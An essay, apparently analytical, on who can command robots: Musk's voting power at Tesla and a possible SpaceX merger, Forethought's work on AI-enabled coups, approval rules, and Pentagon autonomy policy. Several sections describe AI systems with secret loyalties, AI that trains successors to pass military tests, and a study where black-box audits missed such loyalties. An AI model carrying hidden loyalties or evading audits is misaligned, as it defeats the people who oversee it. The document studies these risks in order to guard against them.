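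Musk said he feared ISS and Glass Lewis, proxy advisers that recommend how investors should vote. He called them "corporate terrorists" and argued that many index funds follow their advice, so the two firms in effect control any company in which such funds hold enough shares. The votes since then suggest that he overestimated their influence. Both firms advised against his new pay award, but it passed two weeks after the call with 77% of the votes cast for or against. Both also opposed the re-election of Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, in December 2026, and she kept her seat.

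Electrek replied to Musk that anyone who controls an army must be removable. If the founder breaks his promise, or never meant it, the power to remove him protects everyone else. Musk's argument works only if the founder is more trustworthy than anyone likely to replace him, which shareholders can't know ten years ahead. Any founder will also eventually die or retire, and then someone else will inherit or buy the votes. Fear of a bad successor is therefore a better reason to limit whoever has the job than to give the founder voting control. One such limit is software that rejects certain updates unless an outsider has approved them.

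The reply also has a weakness, because shareholders mostly care about returns and can dismiss a careful founder as easily as a reckless one. Their power to remove a founder protects the public only when his conduct also threatens the share price.

### The pay award of November 2025

Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, contains the full terms of the award. Musk has until September 2035 to earn up to 423,743,904 shares in 12 equal parts, called tranches. Each was worth about 1% of the company when Tesla granted the award, according to Meridian Compensation Partners' *Tesla shareholders approve 2025 CEO performance award*.

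To earn the first tranche, Musk must raise Tesla's stock market value to $2 trillion and meet any one of 12 operating targets. The second requires $2.5 trillion and any two targets, and so on up to $8.5 trillion and all 12. For the last two tranches, he must also produce a succession plan that the board approves.

Eight of the targets are for profit, rising from $50 billion a year to $400 billion in each of three separate years. The other four are 20 million vehicles delivered, 10 million subscriptions to Tesla's driving software, a million robotaxis in service and a million "Bots" delivered. Because any of the targets can count towards the earlier tranches, Musk could in principle earn 11 of the 12 tranches without delivering the million robots.

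Tesla defines a Bot as any mobile product that uses AI, apart from vehicles, so a robotic lawnmower would count. A Bot is delivered when control of it first passes to a third party, so robots that Tesla kept for its own factories would probably not count as delivered. "Control" is used here in the accounting sense, and it may pass to a buyer even if Tesla can still change the robot's software.

Denholm defended the award in a press article that Tesla filed with the regulator, saying of Musk, "He gets nothing if he doesn't perform against the goals". But he could earn shares without meeting the operating targets in two situations. If someone takes over Tesla, only its market value counts. And if laws or regulations substantially hinder Tesla from selling or running robots, robotaxis or driving software, he can earn tranches of shares after September 2028 on market value alone, as long as the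 value has held up for a year. A strict licensing law for humanoids might therefore still let him earn the shares. This gives him less reason to fight such a law, but it also makes his voting power depend less on whether Tesla makes robots that people want.

The award separates voting rights from ownership. Until Musk earns a tranche, Tesla's corporate secretary votes those shares in the same proportions as all other votes. If 60% of the other votes favour a proposal, the secretary votes 60% of the unearned shares for it too, so they don't change the result of an ordinary vote. Once Musk earns a tranche, he can vote those shares as he likes, but he won't own them outright until 2033 at the earliest.

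If he resigns before then, he loses those shares and their votes, but if the board dismisses him without "cause", he keeps every share he has earned. Cause includes a serious criminal conviction, wilful gross misconduct that harms the company, and persistent refusal to follow the board's reasonable instructions. If the board fired him only because it no longer trusted him with the robots, he would still be a very large shareholder.

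By October 2026 Musk had earned none of the tranches, according to Expansión's *Elon Musk podría controlar Tesla sin cumplir las metas de su bono* (2026).

### How hard it is to outvote him

Musk now owns nearly a fifth of Tesla, up from about 13% at the time of the call, probably largely because he has since collected his 2018 award. The board estimated that the full 2025 award would take him to about 29%. With the present number of shares, he would pass 25% at about the sixth tranche, which requires Tesla to be worth $4.5 trillion, compared with about $1.6 trillion today.

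The table shows what these stakes mean if every shareholder votes. An ordinary decision needs more than half the votes. Changing Tesla's governing documents requires two-thirds of all shares, according to a company letter reported in UA.News' *Tesla shareholders vote on re-election of chair Denholm*.

| Musk's share of votes | Other shareholders needed to outvote him | Other shareholders needed to change the governing documents against his wishes |
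|---|---|---|
| 13% | 57% | 77% |
| 20% | 63% | 83% |
| 25% | 67% | 89% |
| 29% | 70% | 94% |

Many shareholders don't vote. If a fifth of the other shares were not voted on a change to the governing documents, Musk could block it with his 20%, because even unanimous support from the rest would be only 64% of all shares. So he is already close to having a veto over the company's basic rules, though other shareholders could still outvote him in an election.

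Opponents would need at least two annual meetings to elect a majority of the board, however, because Tesla elects three of its nine directors each year. In November 2025, a shareholder proposal to elect every director annually won 54% of the votes. The proposal was not binding, and ISS criticised the board for failing to follow it with a binding one in 2026.

At the meeting of 3 December 2026, shareholders re-elected Musk, Denholm and the co-founder JB Straubel for three years. They also approved executives' pay in an advisory vote and kept the company's auditor, according to the preliminary results in MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026). The results announced at the meeting did not include vote counts. The ballot had no shareholder proposals, as Tesla Mag's *Assemblée générale de Tesla* (2026) had noted beforehand. Shareholders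 also did not vote on a merger with SpaceX, the matter that could change Musk's position most.

### Merging with SpaceX

SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, first sold shares to the public in June 2026. It has dual-class shares, with one vote for each ordinary share and ten for each special one. If a founder owned 30 special shares in such a company and the public owned 70 ordinary ones, he would have 300 of the 370 votes, or 81%, with only 30% of the shares.

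Musk holds about 85% of the votes at SpaceX according to Reuters, and 82% according to the bank Barclays. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Could Gain 56% Voting Control in $3.5T SpaceX-Tesla Merger* reports that he can vote some of his SpaceX stock awards before earning them. Tesla's rule on unearned shares prevents him from doing the same at Tesla, where each share has one vote.

Barclays expects that in any merger SpaceX would buy Tesla and pay with its own shares. It estimates that Musk would then own about 37% of the combined company and have about 56% of the votes. The bank's other numbers, reported in Asianet Newsable's *Tesla-SpaceX Merger Could Be Announced As Early As Before December AGM* (2026), give nearly the same ownership figure. Musk owns 48% of SpaceX, which was worth $2.1 trillion, and about 20% of Tesla, which was worth $1.5 trillion, so his stakes come to $1.31 trillion out of $3.6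 trillion, or 36%.

The 56% may be too low. It matches the average of Musk's 82% of the votes at SpaceX and 20% at Tesla, weighted by the companies' values, but that average doesn't account for how few votes ordinary SpaceX shares carry. If each share represents $1 billion of value, other investors own 1,092 SpaceX shares, or 52% of the company, with at least one vote each. If those shares carry 18% of the votes, there must be at least 6,067 votes in all, and Musk has 4,975 of them. Buying Tesla with ordinary shares would add 1,500 votes, 300 of them his, which would give him 5,275 out of 7,567, or about 70%. Barclays may have assumed terms that would dilute his votes further.

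With either figure, Musk could choose every director alone, and nobody could dismiss him without his consent. Both figures are well above the 25% he had asked for, and shareholders could not fire him if he went insane, though he had said they should be able to. Charles Elson, who founded a centre for corporate governance at the University of Delaware, called the pay award "a distraction from the real story, which is complete control".

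Musk would probably lose most or all of the award in the merger. If Tesla is taken over, he forfeits every tranche whose market-value target it hasn't reached. SpaceX would have to pay about 25% more than Tesla's present market value of $1.6 trillion for him to earn the first tranche. But he would gain a majority of the votes without having to deliver any robots.

A merger would also bring together several of the parties that can change what a robot does. Tesla makes Optimus, and SpaceX owns the Grok AI models and the Starlink satellite network. Barclays sees combining such assets as the main value of the deal, and says that separate board processes now slow decisions on a joint chip project. That delay is a drawback for investors, but the need for two boards to agree is useful to anyone worried about one person commanding a large fleet.

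### The promised safeguards

Both companies have set up special committees of directors to negotiate. Tesla's consists of Denholm, Kathleen Wilson-Thompson and Jack Hartung, and the investment bank Evercore is advising them. Musk has said he is staying out of the discussions because of his conflict of interest. But SpaceX has said any deal needs his approval as its controlling shareholder, so both committees have to consider what he would accept.

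EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026) reports that a merger would also need support from more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares, not just half of the votes cast. Shares that aren't voted therefore count against the deal. However, if Musk may vote his own 20%, he needs only another 30%, or three-eighths of the shares others hold. A rule that counted only the other shareholders' votes would protect them better.

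The unearned award shares could also make the threshold easier to reach, unless the merger terms exclude them. Suppose there are 1,000 shares, 100 of them unearned, and that 600 of the other 900 vote, with 450 in favour. The secretary would apparently vote 75 of the unearned shares in favour. That would make 525 out of 1,000, and the merger would pass. Without the unearned shares, the 450 votes in favour would be exactly half of 900, just short of a majority.

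Antitrust officials would also review the merger, although Barclays expects the Trump administration to be fairly supportive and thinks the boards are unlikely to block it. On 3 December Denholm told shareholders that the talks had progressed but the two sides had "not yet reached agreement", according to *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026).

These safeguards are meant to get Tesla's shareholders a fair price. A committee could do that and still give one man permanent control of a robot maker, because the people who will live and work near the robots take no part in the negotiations.

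### What company law can do about robots

Tesla's directors have the most direct power over Musk. Five of the nine could dismiss him, or require two executives to approve each Optimus update before it goes out. If he persistently refused to comply, they would have cause to fire him and deny him the unvested shares. But Musk and his brother Kimbal are both on the board, and the other directors depend largely on management to tell them what the software does. After a merger on the terms Barclays expects, Musk could replace any director who voted for such an order.

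Shareholders can elect new directors over a couple of years, as long as Musk lacks a majority of the votes. They can also propose that Tesla publish who may command its robots. Such a proposal would probably be advisory, but it would cost little to file, and the vote would show how much investors care about the issue.

Courts can stop a company from breaking the law, and anyone injured by a robot can sue without owning shares. Suing the directors on the company's behalf is much harder. Tesla is a Texas corporation, and its bylaws reserve such suits for shareholders with at least 3% of the stock, a stake now worth about $48 billion. In 2025 shareholders rejected a proposal to repeal this threshold by 1.82 billion votes to 611 million. When Tesla was still a Delaware company, an investor with nine shares was able to challenge Musk's 2018 pay award. A Delaware judge struck down the award twice,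 as critics noted in a letter reproduced by FinancialReports, but the state's supreme court restored it in December 2025. Even the successful stage of the case took more than five years, far too slow to stop a misuse of robots that lasted one evening.

Regulators can act without shareholder approval, however many votes Musk controls. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits within days of obtaining the full crash video. But no American agency issues a comparable permit for humanoids. San Mateo County's permits apply to the shop or restaurant that uses a robot, and the federal bar on foreign-made models exempts robots that meet its test for American manufacture.

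Of the people in this list, only Tesla's own staff might stop an order before it reached the robots. An engineer who has to prepare or sign an update can refuse. Unless Tesla requires multi-party authorisation for updates, her refusal will accomplish little if Musk can fire her and ask a colleague.

### Votes and commands

A person can have voting control of a company without technical command of its robots, and vice versa. Musk's shares don't give him a password to any robot. As chief executive, he can tell staff to send the robots an update whether he owns 13% of Tesla or half of it, unless an internal rule prevents them from obeying. An engineer with the right keys might be able to send one without owning any shares.

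Shareholder votes mainly determine how long someone keeps the job that gives him command of the robots. If a chief executive ordered his company's robots to help him seize power, dismissing him would not stop them until someone revoked his access and the robots received the change. A majority shareholder, on the other hand, might be unable to misuse a fleet if it accepted certain orders only with an outsider's approval. He might still use his votes to remove that requirement, so it would be safest to put it in a law or a contract that he couldn't change alone.

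Tesla's filing on the award covers votes and targets, and the page Tesla (2026) used to campaign for its directors covers products and factories. Neither explains who can command an Optimus or approve its updates. A buyer would want to know how many people must sign an update, whether she can refuse one and keep using the robot, and whether a remote operator, like those apparently used in some of Tesla's demonstrations, can take over without her permission.

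### How many robots there are to control

Tesla has not yet built anything like an army. Its campaign page lists more than 10 million vehicles delivered but gives no figure for Optimus. The page mentions a high-volume production line under construction in Fremont, California. Musk told the December meeting that this line should eventually make a million robots a year. He expected Tesla to be making a useful robot at scale around the last quarter of 2027, and warned that this was much harder than building prototypes. He also guessed that Optimus could one day bring in about 80% of Tesla's revenue.

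Counterpoint counted about 38,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026. If Tesla starts selling Optimus at the beginning of 2028, it will have to deliver about 130,000 a year to reach a million by the award's deadline. That is possible if the Fremont line comes anywhere near its planned capacity, but Musk's dates deserve some scepticism. At the same meeting he said that Tesla's software was "very close" to letting drivers sleep on the way to their destination, and he had said the same at the meeting a year earlier.

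In October 2026 Barclays expected the companies to announce a merger within six to twelve months, so Musk may have a deal for majority control before Tesla makes useful robots at scale.

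## The proposal to divide command of military robots

A shareholder who misused a company's household robots would still have to face the police and the army, but he might not if the army consisted largely of robots. Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic has warned of this danger. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine it in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI might change society. They want a rule that no single person may command enough military robots to overthrow a government.

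### Why a coup needs soldiers

Even a dictator needs people to drive tanks, guard ministries and arrest his opponents, and each of them can refuse an order, carry it out badly or warn someone. Forethought argues that this dependence spreads power through a society. Soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt coups, because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

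Soldiers' expectations about who will win a coup may matter as much as their loyalty. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview on AXRP, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers want to avoid fighting one another, so they side with whoever seems likely to win. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that they have won, or they gather the generals, declare that everyone present supports the coup, and wait to see if anybody objects. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could succeed this way even if most of the other soldiers disliked the new leader, as long as they didn't know how many others felt the same.

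A robot soldier obeys whomever its developers trained it to obey, and need not be swayed by who is winning or what those around it think, so one person could command a force without persuading anybody. Davidson says that if 10% of an army's robots served a plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the plotter could win. Designing robots to do nothing whenever they are unsure whose orders are lawful could therefore help a plotter.

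*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated power alone does not show that a catastrophe would follow, and that anyone who predicts one must explain why the available ways of correcting the problem would fail. Forethought explains this well for armies, where the last safeguard is soldiers' refusal to obey and robots could remove it. Its explanation is weaker for courts, legislatures and voters, who could act earlier, while the army was still buying the robots.

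### Four ways to take power with robots

The simplest way for military robots to become loyal to one person is through a flawed command structure. Suppose a country fears war and rushes to buy robot soldiers. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both him and the law without settling which comes first. When he orders them to surround the parliament, some obey. These robots have what is called a singular loyalty, because they openly obey one person above the law and the institution they serve.

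This route requires no secrecy. Today's military AI already just follows instructions and leaves legal judgements to its human operators. Davidson told AXRP that programming robots to obey the president might be legal under current US law. He thinks it would go against the Constitution's evident purpose, but its drafters did not have robot armies in mind.

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it is built to covertly serve someone other than its apparent master. Forethought considers the head of a leading AI company the person most likely to create one. In this scenario, he replaces his engineers with AI systems that obey him, then orders them to build the next generation to secretly serve him too. Each generation passes the loyalty to the next, until one designs or runs the army's robots. The army tests the robots before deploying them, but the AI systems that built them have also trained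 them to pass the tests.

Davidson considers secret loyalty technically much harder to achieve than open loyalty. Someone might test a stored copy of the AI five years later with better methods. The plotter's control would also have to survive in hundreds of specialised systems that run different weapons, and military contractors would review those systems. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers trained the first test models with secret loyalties. Auditors who could only question a model usually missed the loyalty, even when told whom to suspect, but checks of the training data worked well.

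Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, suggested that fear might deter a plotter, who couldn't be sure that an AI he had taught to deceive everyone else wasn't deceiving him too. Davidson replied that the plotter could keep some tests private and never train the AI to pass them. He conceded that a company worried about its AI's hidden aims would hesitate to deploy it in the army quickly, which a coup would probably require.

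A group with far better hacking tools than anyone else could seize some of the robots and disable the rest, without help from anyone in the army or its suppliers. This would be easiest if most of the robots ran the same software. Unitree's robots were vulnerable in a similar way because they shared a key.

All of these routes require an army that already uses robots. A plotter could instead build a private force in secret. Today this would take many workers and a long time, and somebody would reveal the plan. If AI could design the weapons and robots could make them, a few people might do it quickly by themselves. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government tries to break up a very rich AI company, and the chief executive has his general-purpose robots build thousands of small armed drones.

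### How capable the AI would have to be

The argument assumes AI far beyond anything that existed in 2025. This AI would have to surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking, and control robots that could fully replace soldiers. The paper acknowledges broad disagreement about whether and when this will happen, but says many researchers and industry leaders find it plausible within five or ten years. It also cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour once factories mass-produce them.

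Most humanoid robots still entertain audiences, guide visitors or collect training data, so an army of them is not close. But coup plotters wouldn't need to automate the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions, each typically several hundred to a thousand soldiers, when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The robots also don't have to be humanoid. Davidson calls robots replacing soldiers one for one a simplification, and expects a complicated mixture of drones, vehicles and other machines.

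Hacking tools may become dangerous before robot soldiers do. A 2026 forum post, *mythos and ai enabled coups*, argues that a plotter would need fewer people to cause targeted disruption with Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for public release. This makes some routes to a coup more plausible, but shutting down a power station is still much easier than commanding an army.

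Some of the danger may not depend on advanced AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different kinds of government and identifies features that help authoritarian rule, including centralised data, gaps in oversight and the merging of civilian and military systems. These features are only loosely related to the type of government and don't require very accurate AI. The study doesn't show that such systems could carry out a coup, but it suggests that governments should not wait for superhuman AI before deciding who may command which systems.

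When asked, Davidson put the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he called "very made up". He described two uncertain steps with a probability of roughly 40% each, which together would give 16%, and added that the true figure might be higher because either a company or the government could attempt a coup. The estimate is useful mainly as a sign that he takes the risk seriously.

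### Ways to divide command

One way to divide command is to keep the ordinary military hierarchy and put each small group of robots under a different human officer. Suppose an army has 100,000 robots and 200 officers who command 500 each. A general who wants to station 3,000 robots outside the parliament must persuade six officers. If each officer independently has a 5% chance of agreeing, the chance that six chosen at random all agree is about 1 in 64 million.

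However, a plotter would look for willing officers, and among 200 such officers there would be about ten, more than he needs. The arrangement protects the country mainly because he has to find them without approaching anyone who would report him. It protects the country much less if he also controls promotions and can put his friends in charge of the robots nearest the capital.

The other way is multi-party authorisation, which would let a large group of robots act together once several people had approved the order. Forethought suggests that larger changes of objective could require more approvals, and that a court could veto unlawful orders. This suits machines that have to coordinate quickly over a wide area. But it would leave perhaps three or five people in control of the whole force, whereas the hierarchy would involve 200.

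Neither arrangement helps if the robots secretly obey someone else. The authors therefore want armies to buy from several suppliers, so that no one supplier could subvert enough robots for a coup. The suppliers would also have to use AI from different companies, because one company's AI could otherwise plant the same loyalty in every supplier's products. Davidson adds that one company's AI could run a robot and a rival's could shut it down, so that a plotter would have to corrupt both.

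Forethought also proposes a remote off-switch that would work even if the robot's neural network did not behave as intended. It would stop robots that attempted a coup, but an enemy who stole the codes could switch off the army during a war. The switch might need multi-party authorisation too, which would make it slower to use against a coup.

The paper is more tentative about a ban on autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens. Under the ban, only human soldiers could act against an uprising, so they could still refuse. The ban would be fairly easy to explain to the public, but robots would have to tell citizens from foreign invaders, and a plotter could call his opponents foreign agents. He also might not need the robots to fire, since they could stop a vote just by blocking the doors.

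The proposal would therefore apply similar rules to any group of general-purpose robots that someone could quickly turn into a military force. A large fleet of humanoid security guards might qualify even if its owner had bought no weapons.

### What a second approval is worth

The following numbers are invented to illustrate how approval rules work. Suppose that in a crisis each official has a 5% chance of approving an unlawful order, and that each decides independently. Each can answer the phone 95% of the time and, if reached, always approves a lawful order.

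With one commander, an unlawful order has a 5% chance of going through. If two officials must both approve, the chance is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If any two of three will do, either exactly two approve or all three do:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or 0.725%.

The last column of the table adds a 2% chance that somebody coerces all the officials at once, for example by holding them at gunpoint in the same building.

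| Approvals needed | Unlawful order succeeds | Lawful order gets through | Unlawful order succeeds, with possible coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 99.99% | 16.0% |
| One commander | 5% | 95% | 6.9% |
| Two of two | 0.25% | 90.25% | 2.2% |
| Two of three | 0.725% | 99.275% | 2.7% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 99.88% | 2.1% |

San Francisco's short-lived policy on lethal police robots let any one of several people give the order, which is worse than having a single commander. Requiring two officials to agree makes abuse much rarer, but almost 10% of lawful orders fail because one of them is asleep or out of contact. Requiring any two of three officials to agree makes both abuse and failed lawful orders rarer than under a single commander.

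With a 2% chance that a single event coerces all the officials, the two-of-three risk becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725, or about 2.7%. Roughly three-quarters of that comes from the joint coercion. Adding two more officials cuts the independent part of the risk to about a sixth, but the total falls only from 2.7% to 2.1%. It would be better to put the officials in different cities. If that halved the chance of coercing them all, the two-of-three risk would fall to 1.7% without requiring anyone else to respond.

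Officials can also fail together because the same person chose them. Suppose a president fills all three posts with loyalists who would each approve an unlawful order with probability 60%. Under a two-of-three rule, the order would pass 65% of the time, more often than if one of them decided alone. Having the officials appointed separately matters at least as much as the number of signatures required. The president might choose one official, the legislature another and the courts a third.

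The officials' keys have to be separate too, as with software updates that need two signatures. Each robot should check the signatures itself, because if a central server did it, whoever controlled the server could skip the check.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI-enabled nuclear command system that shows its operators proper authentication records and confirmations from an ally while its hidden decision-making moves towards a launch. Any approval rule is vulnerable to this kind of deception, because three honest officials who all read the same false screen provide about as much protection as one. They need at least one source of information that doesn't pass through the AI whose orders they are approving.

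### Delay and disputed orders

A commander under fire may object that he can't wait for signatures. Suppose three officials would take two, five and thirty minutes to sign. The commander would wait two minutes if one signature were enough, five if two were required, and thirty if all three were. Even two minutes is far too long to wait when a missile is incoming and must be shot down.

The army could avoid most of this delay by applying the rule to large movements of force instead of each shot. Officials would approve in advance where the robots may operate and what they may defend against. The robots could then shoot down the missile at once, but could not leave for the capital without new approvals. Moving thousands of machines to a capital takes time anyway, so a five-minute wait would rarely matter. This approach fits Forethought's idea that larger changes of objective should require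 approval from more people. The advance approvals would still need careful limits, since a plotter might obtain one to "defend" the parliament and then use it to occupy the building.

Delay can also be useful. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, after which Robert Kennedy wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. During the crisis, a Soviet submarine captain who was wrongly convinced that war had begun considered launching a nuclear torpedo, but a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, persuaded him not to.

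In the usual account, three officers on the submarine had to agree and only Arkhipov refused. A two-of-three rule would have allowed them to fire the torpedo. Unanimity therefore seems better for irreversible acts, such as using a nuclear weapon, while a two-of-three rule seems better for defending a city, where failing to act may be the greater danger.

Approvals work least well when people dispute who holds office. If two politicians each claim to have won a presidential election, each may appoint a defence secretary with the right to approve orders. The robots, or whoever manages their keys, must then accept one secretary's signatures or reject both. If they reject both, the army cannot act, and anyone who controls a small force of their own has an advantage. A country could reduce this risk by keeping the existing approvers in place until a court settled the dispute, though a losing candidate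 who had appointed them would have a reason to prolong the case.

### Robots that judge whether an order is lawful

Forethought also wants developers to train military robots to follow the law and refuse orders that break it. This would give robots some of a good soldier's caution and protect against a plot that all the approvers had joined.

But laws are often ambiguous, and the paper describes problems with each way robots could interpret them. If robots followed the intentions of whoever wrote their rules, the writers would have great power, especially if they had intentions that nobody else could see in the text. If robots acted on predictions of what a court or committee would decide, the judges could stage the coup themselves by ruling that they were now in charge of the government. If robots interpreted the text on their own, someone might find a loophole that nobody had anticipated.

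Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that robots might predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its members were acting in good faith. An AI can apply a vague phrase like "good faith", as people do, but an outsider would have trouble checking whether it had done so correctly. The proposal's firmest recommendation is the more modest one that developers and independent testers should put enormous effort into finding strange cases, including absurd ones, and see how the robots behave in each.

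Part of the difficulty is establishing the facts rather than interpreting the law. A general might falsely tell the robots that armed terrorists have taken over the parliament. Rescuing the members would be lawful and arresting them would not, but both operations would begin with the same order to enter the building. A robot might notice that there are no terrorists, as a human soldier might, but only once it was inside.

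Filan also objected that perfect obedience to the law could make a country too stable. American independence was illegal under British law. If robots always enforced the law, no region could break away unlawfully, even from a cruel government. Davidson admitted that he had not thought much about how often lawbreaking had done good. He replied that an automated army will respond to such situations in some way whether or not anyone chooses how, so people should choose carefully.

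A shorter list of forbidden acts might avoid part of this problem. Developers could train robots never to detain judges, seize a broadcaster or enter the legislature without its speaker's consent. Testers could check such rules far more easily than obedience to the whole law. The list would not stop every coup, and plotters would look for gaps in it, but they would have to do without several of the usual first steps.

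### Leaders who remove the safeguards

A leader powerful enough to attempt a coup may also be powerful enough to abolish the rules against one. The paper acknowledges this and gives several reasons to think the rules would still help.

Some safeguards need another party's consent to change. For example, a government can't alter a supplier's terms of service on its own. Removing other safeguards would take power or information away from people who could resist. A safeguard that hardly burdens the army is also harder to attack, because a leader can't plausibly call it an obstacle. Many leaders may be opportunists who would seize power if it were easy but wouldn't spend years preparing. And nobody yet knows who will be able to seize power, so even powerful people have a reason to agree on limits now.

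The argument about opportunists seems the strongest, because it doesn't require the safeguards to survive a determined attack. The argument about contracts is weaker, since a government that dislikes one supplier's terms can look for another. Much also depends on whether a rule is a law or an internal policy. Forethought notes that internal policies are easier to establish than laws, but also easier to remove. The Pentagon's existing policy on autonomous weapons is a directive, which the department can rewrite without a vote in Congress.

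The biggest gap in the proposal may be the power to dismiss approvers. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy, but the next official in line carried out the order.

In the earlier example, three fixed officials are each 5% likely to approve an unlawful order, and a two-of-three rule fails 0.725% of the time. If a president can keep replacing those who refuse, and works through 20 candidates, the chance that he finds at least two willing ones rises to about 26%. A rule that new approvers gain their keys only after 60 days, or only once the legislature confirms them, would remove most of that advantage. It would also give the public some warning, since a president who dismisses several approvers in a week is probably seeking approval for an unlawful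 order.

### When human soldiers obeyed

The proposal is meant to preserve or imitate soldiers' ability to refuse, but soldiers often haven't refused. Forethought cites more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and human forces carried out all of them. Individual refusals can also fail. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, a Chinese general, declined to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army sent the troops anyway and put him on trial.

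This history weakens the claim that robots would necessarily be worse. In a country where officers stage a coup every decade, robots that needed approvals from three institutions might be safer than the present army. But a country whose soldiers have been loyal to its constitution for two centuries would be replacing a check that has worked well with one that nobody has tried. The concern about established democracies therefore seems justified, though it is less clear that the paper's conclusion applies everywhere.

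The rest of the population can also refuse to cooperate after a coup has succeeded. Davidson describes a case in Ghana where the military handed power back to a more democratic government because so many people were unhappy with how the country was being run. He thinks sufficiently advanced AI could make such a handover less likely, because the new rulers could use it to replace people who would not cooperate.

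Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a related argument that does not assume that anyone is plotting. They argue that the police and army keep a government connected to its people in two ways. A government can't treat its forces, or the families and towns they come from, too badly, because the forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders. Each step in automating these forces weakens both checks, even if governments automate for ordinary reasons such as saving money or keeping up with a rival.

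On this view, dividing command solves only part of the problem. Three officials with keys can stop one of them from misusing the robots. But all three might approve a harsh but lawful crackdown that many of 100,000 soldiers with relatives in every town would have resisted. Even robots trained to follow the law would carry it out. Forethought's ban on domestic use would help more against such a crackdown, because the government would still need people to act against its citizens.

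Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that institutions will reliably correct one another. A company can use its wealth to influence the legislature that is supposed to regulate it, and a legislature given new powers to control AI may become harder for voters to control. The court that holds a veto over robot armies could also lose its independence, because everyone who wanted to use the robots would have a reason to influence who sat on it.

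The rules also depend on a state that already divides power. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose checks and balances among people, governments, companies and AI systems, but acknowledge that these require a government structure capable of distributing power. In a country where one man appoints the generals, the judges and the heads of the arms companies, he would control all three signatures. Davidson told AXRP that already autocratic countries such as China and Russia are at very large risk, and that he sometimes feels a bit hopeless about prevention there. He mainly suggests that people who still have some power there should recognise the danger and act before their leaders have robots that can replace them.

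## The Pentagon, Anthropic and who sets limits on autonomous weapons

Three senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before the US military may use them. This resembles the multi-party authorisation that Forethought wants, but the officials approve a type of weapon, not each order it is given. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", and the two sides are still in court.

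### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense issued *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Under the revised directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It still counts as autonomous if someone watches it and can call it off. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

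If an officer sees five enemy tanks on a road and sends a drone to destroy them, the drone is semi-autonomous because she chose the targets, even if it flies itself and decides when to strike. If she tells it to destroy any tank of a certain model within ten miles, the drone is autonomous because it selects the targets itself.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". According to War on the Rocks, it doesn't require a "human in the loop" who approves each strike, though many people think it does.

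An autonomous weapon normally needs two senior reviews on top of the usual tests, one before formal development begins and one before troops receive it. Three officials must all approve it each time. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that operators can switch the weapon off and that it will stop or ask for instructions if it can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. A substantial change to the algorithms or targets requires new reviews. This is stricter than San Mateo County's permits, under which a restaurant reports a robot's new behaviour after the fact.

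Semi-autonomous weapons don't need these reviews. Neither do supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones by firing at objects, such as incoming missiles, rather than at people. The directive doesn't cover unarmed robots, so it wouldn't apply to a crowd of unarmed humanoids blocking the doors of a parliament.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials asks. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a significant loophole. In mid-2026, the Pentagon put its drone and robot programmes under an office that reports to the deputy secretary, Steven Feinberg, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). This made the loophole more worrying, because the official responsible for getting drones to the troops can now also waive the review of the riskiest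 ones.

There is little evidence on how well the reviews work. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one (Breaking Defense, 2023). Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or officials had waived the review for those that did. In 2023 it was still unclear whether any weapon had undergone a review.

The directive doesn't limit how many weapons one commander may direct. Reviewers could consider the number when they decide whether a design leaves enough room for human judgment, but they don't have to. The proposed rules for delivery drones are stricter on this point, because they cap a company with a permit at 100 drones.

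### Orders to rewrite the rules

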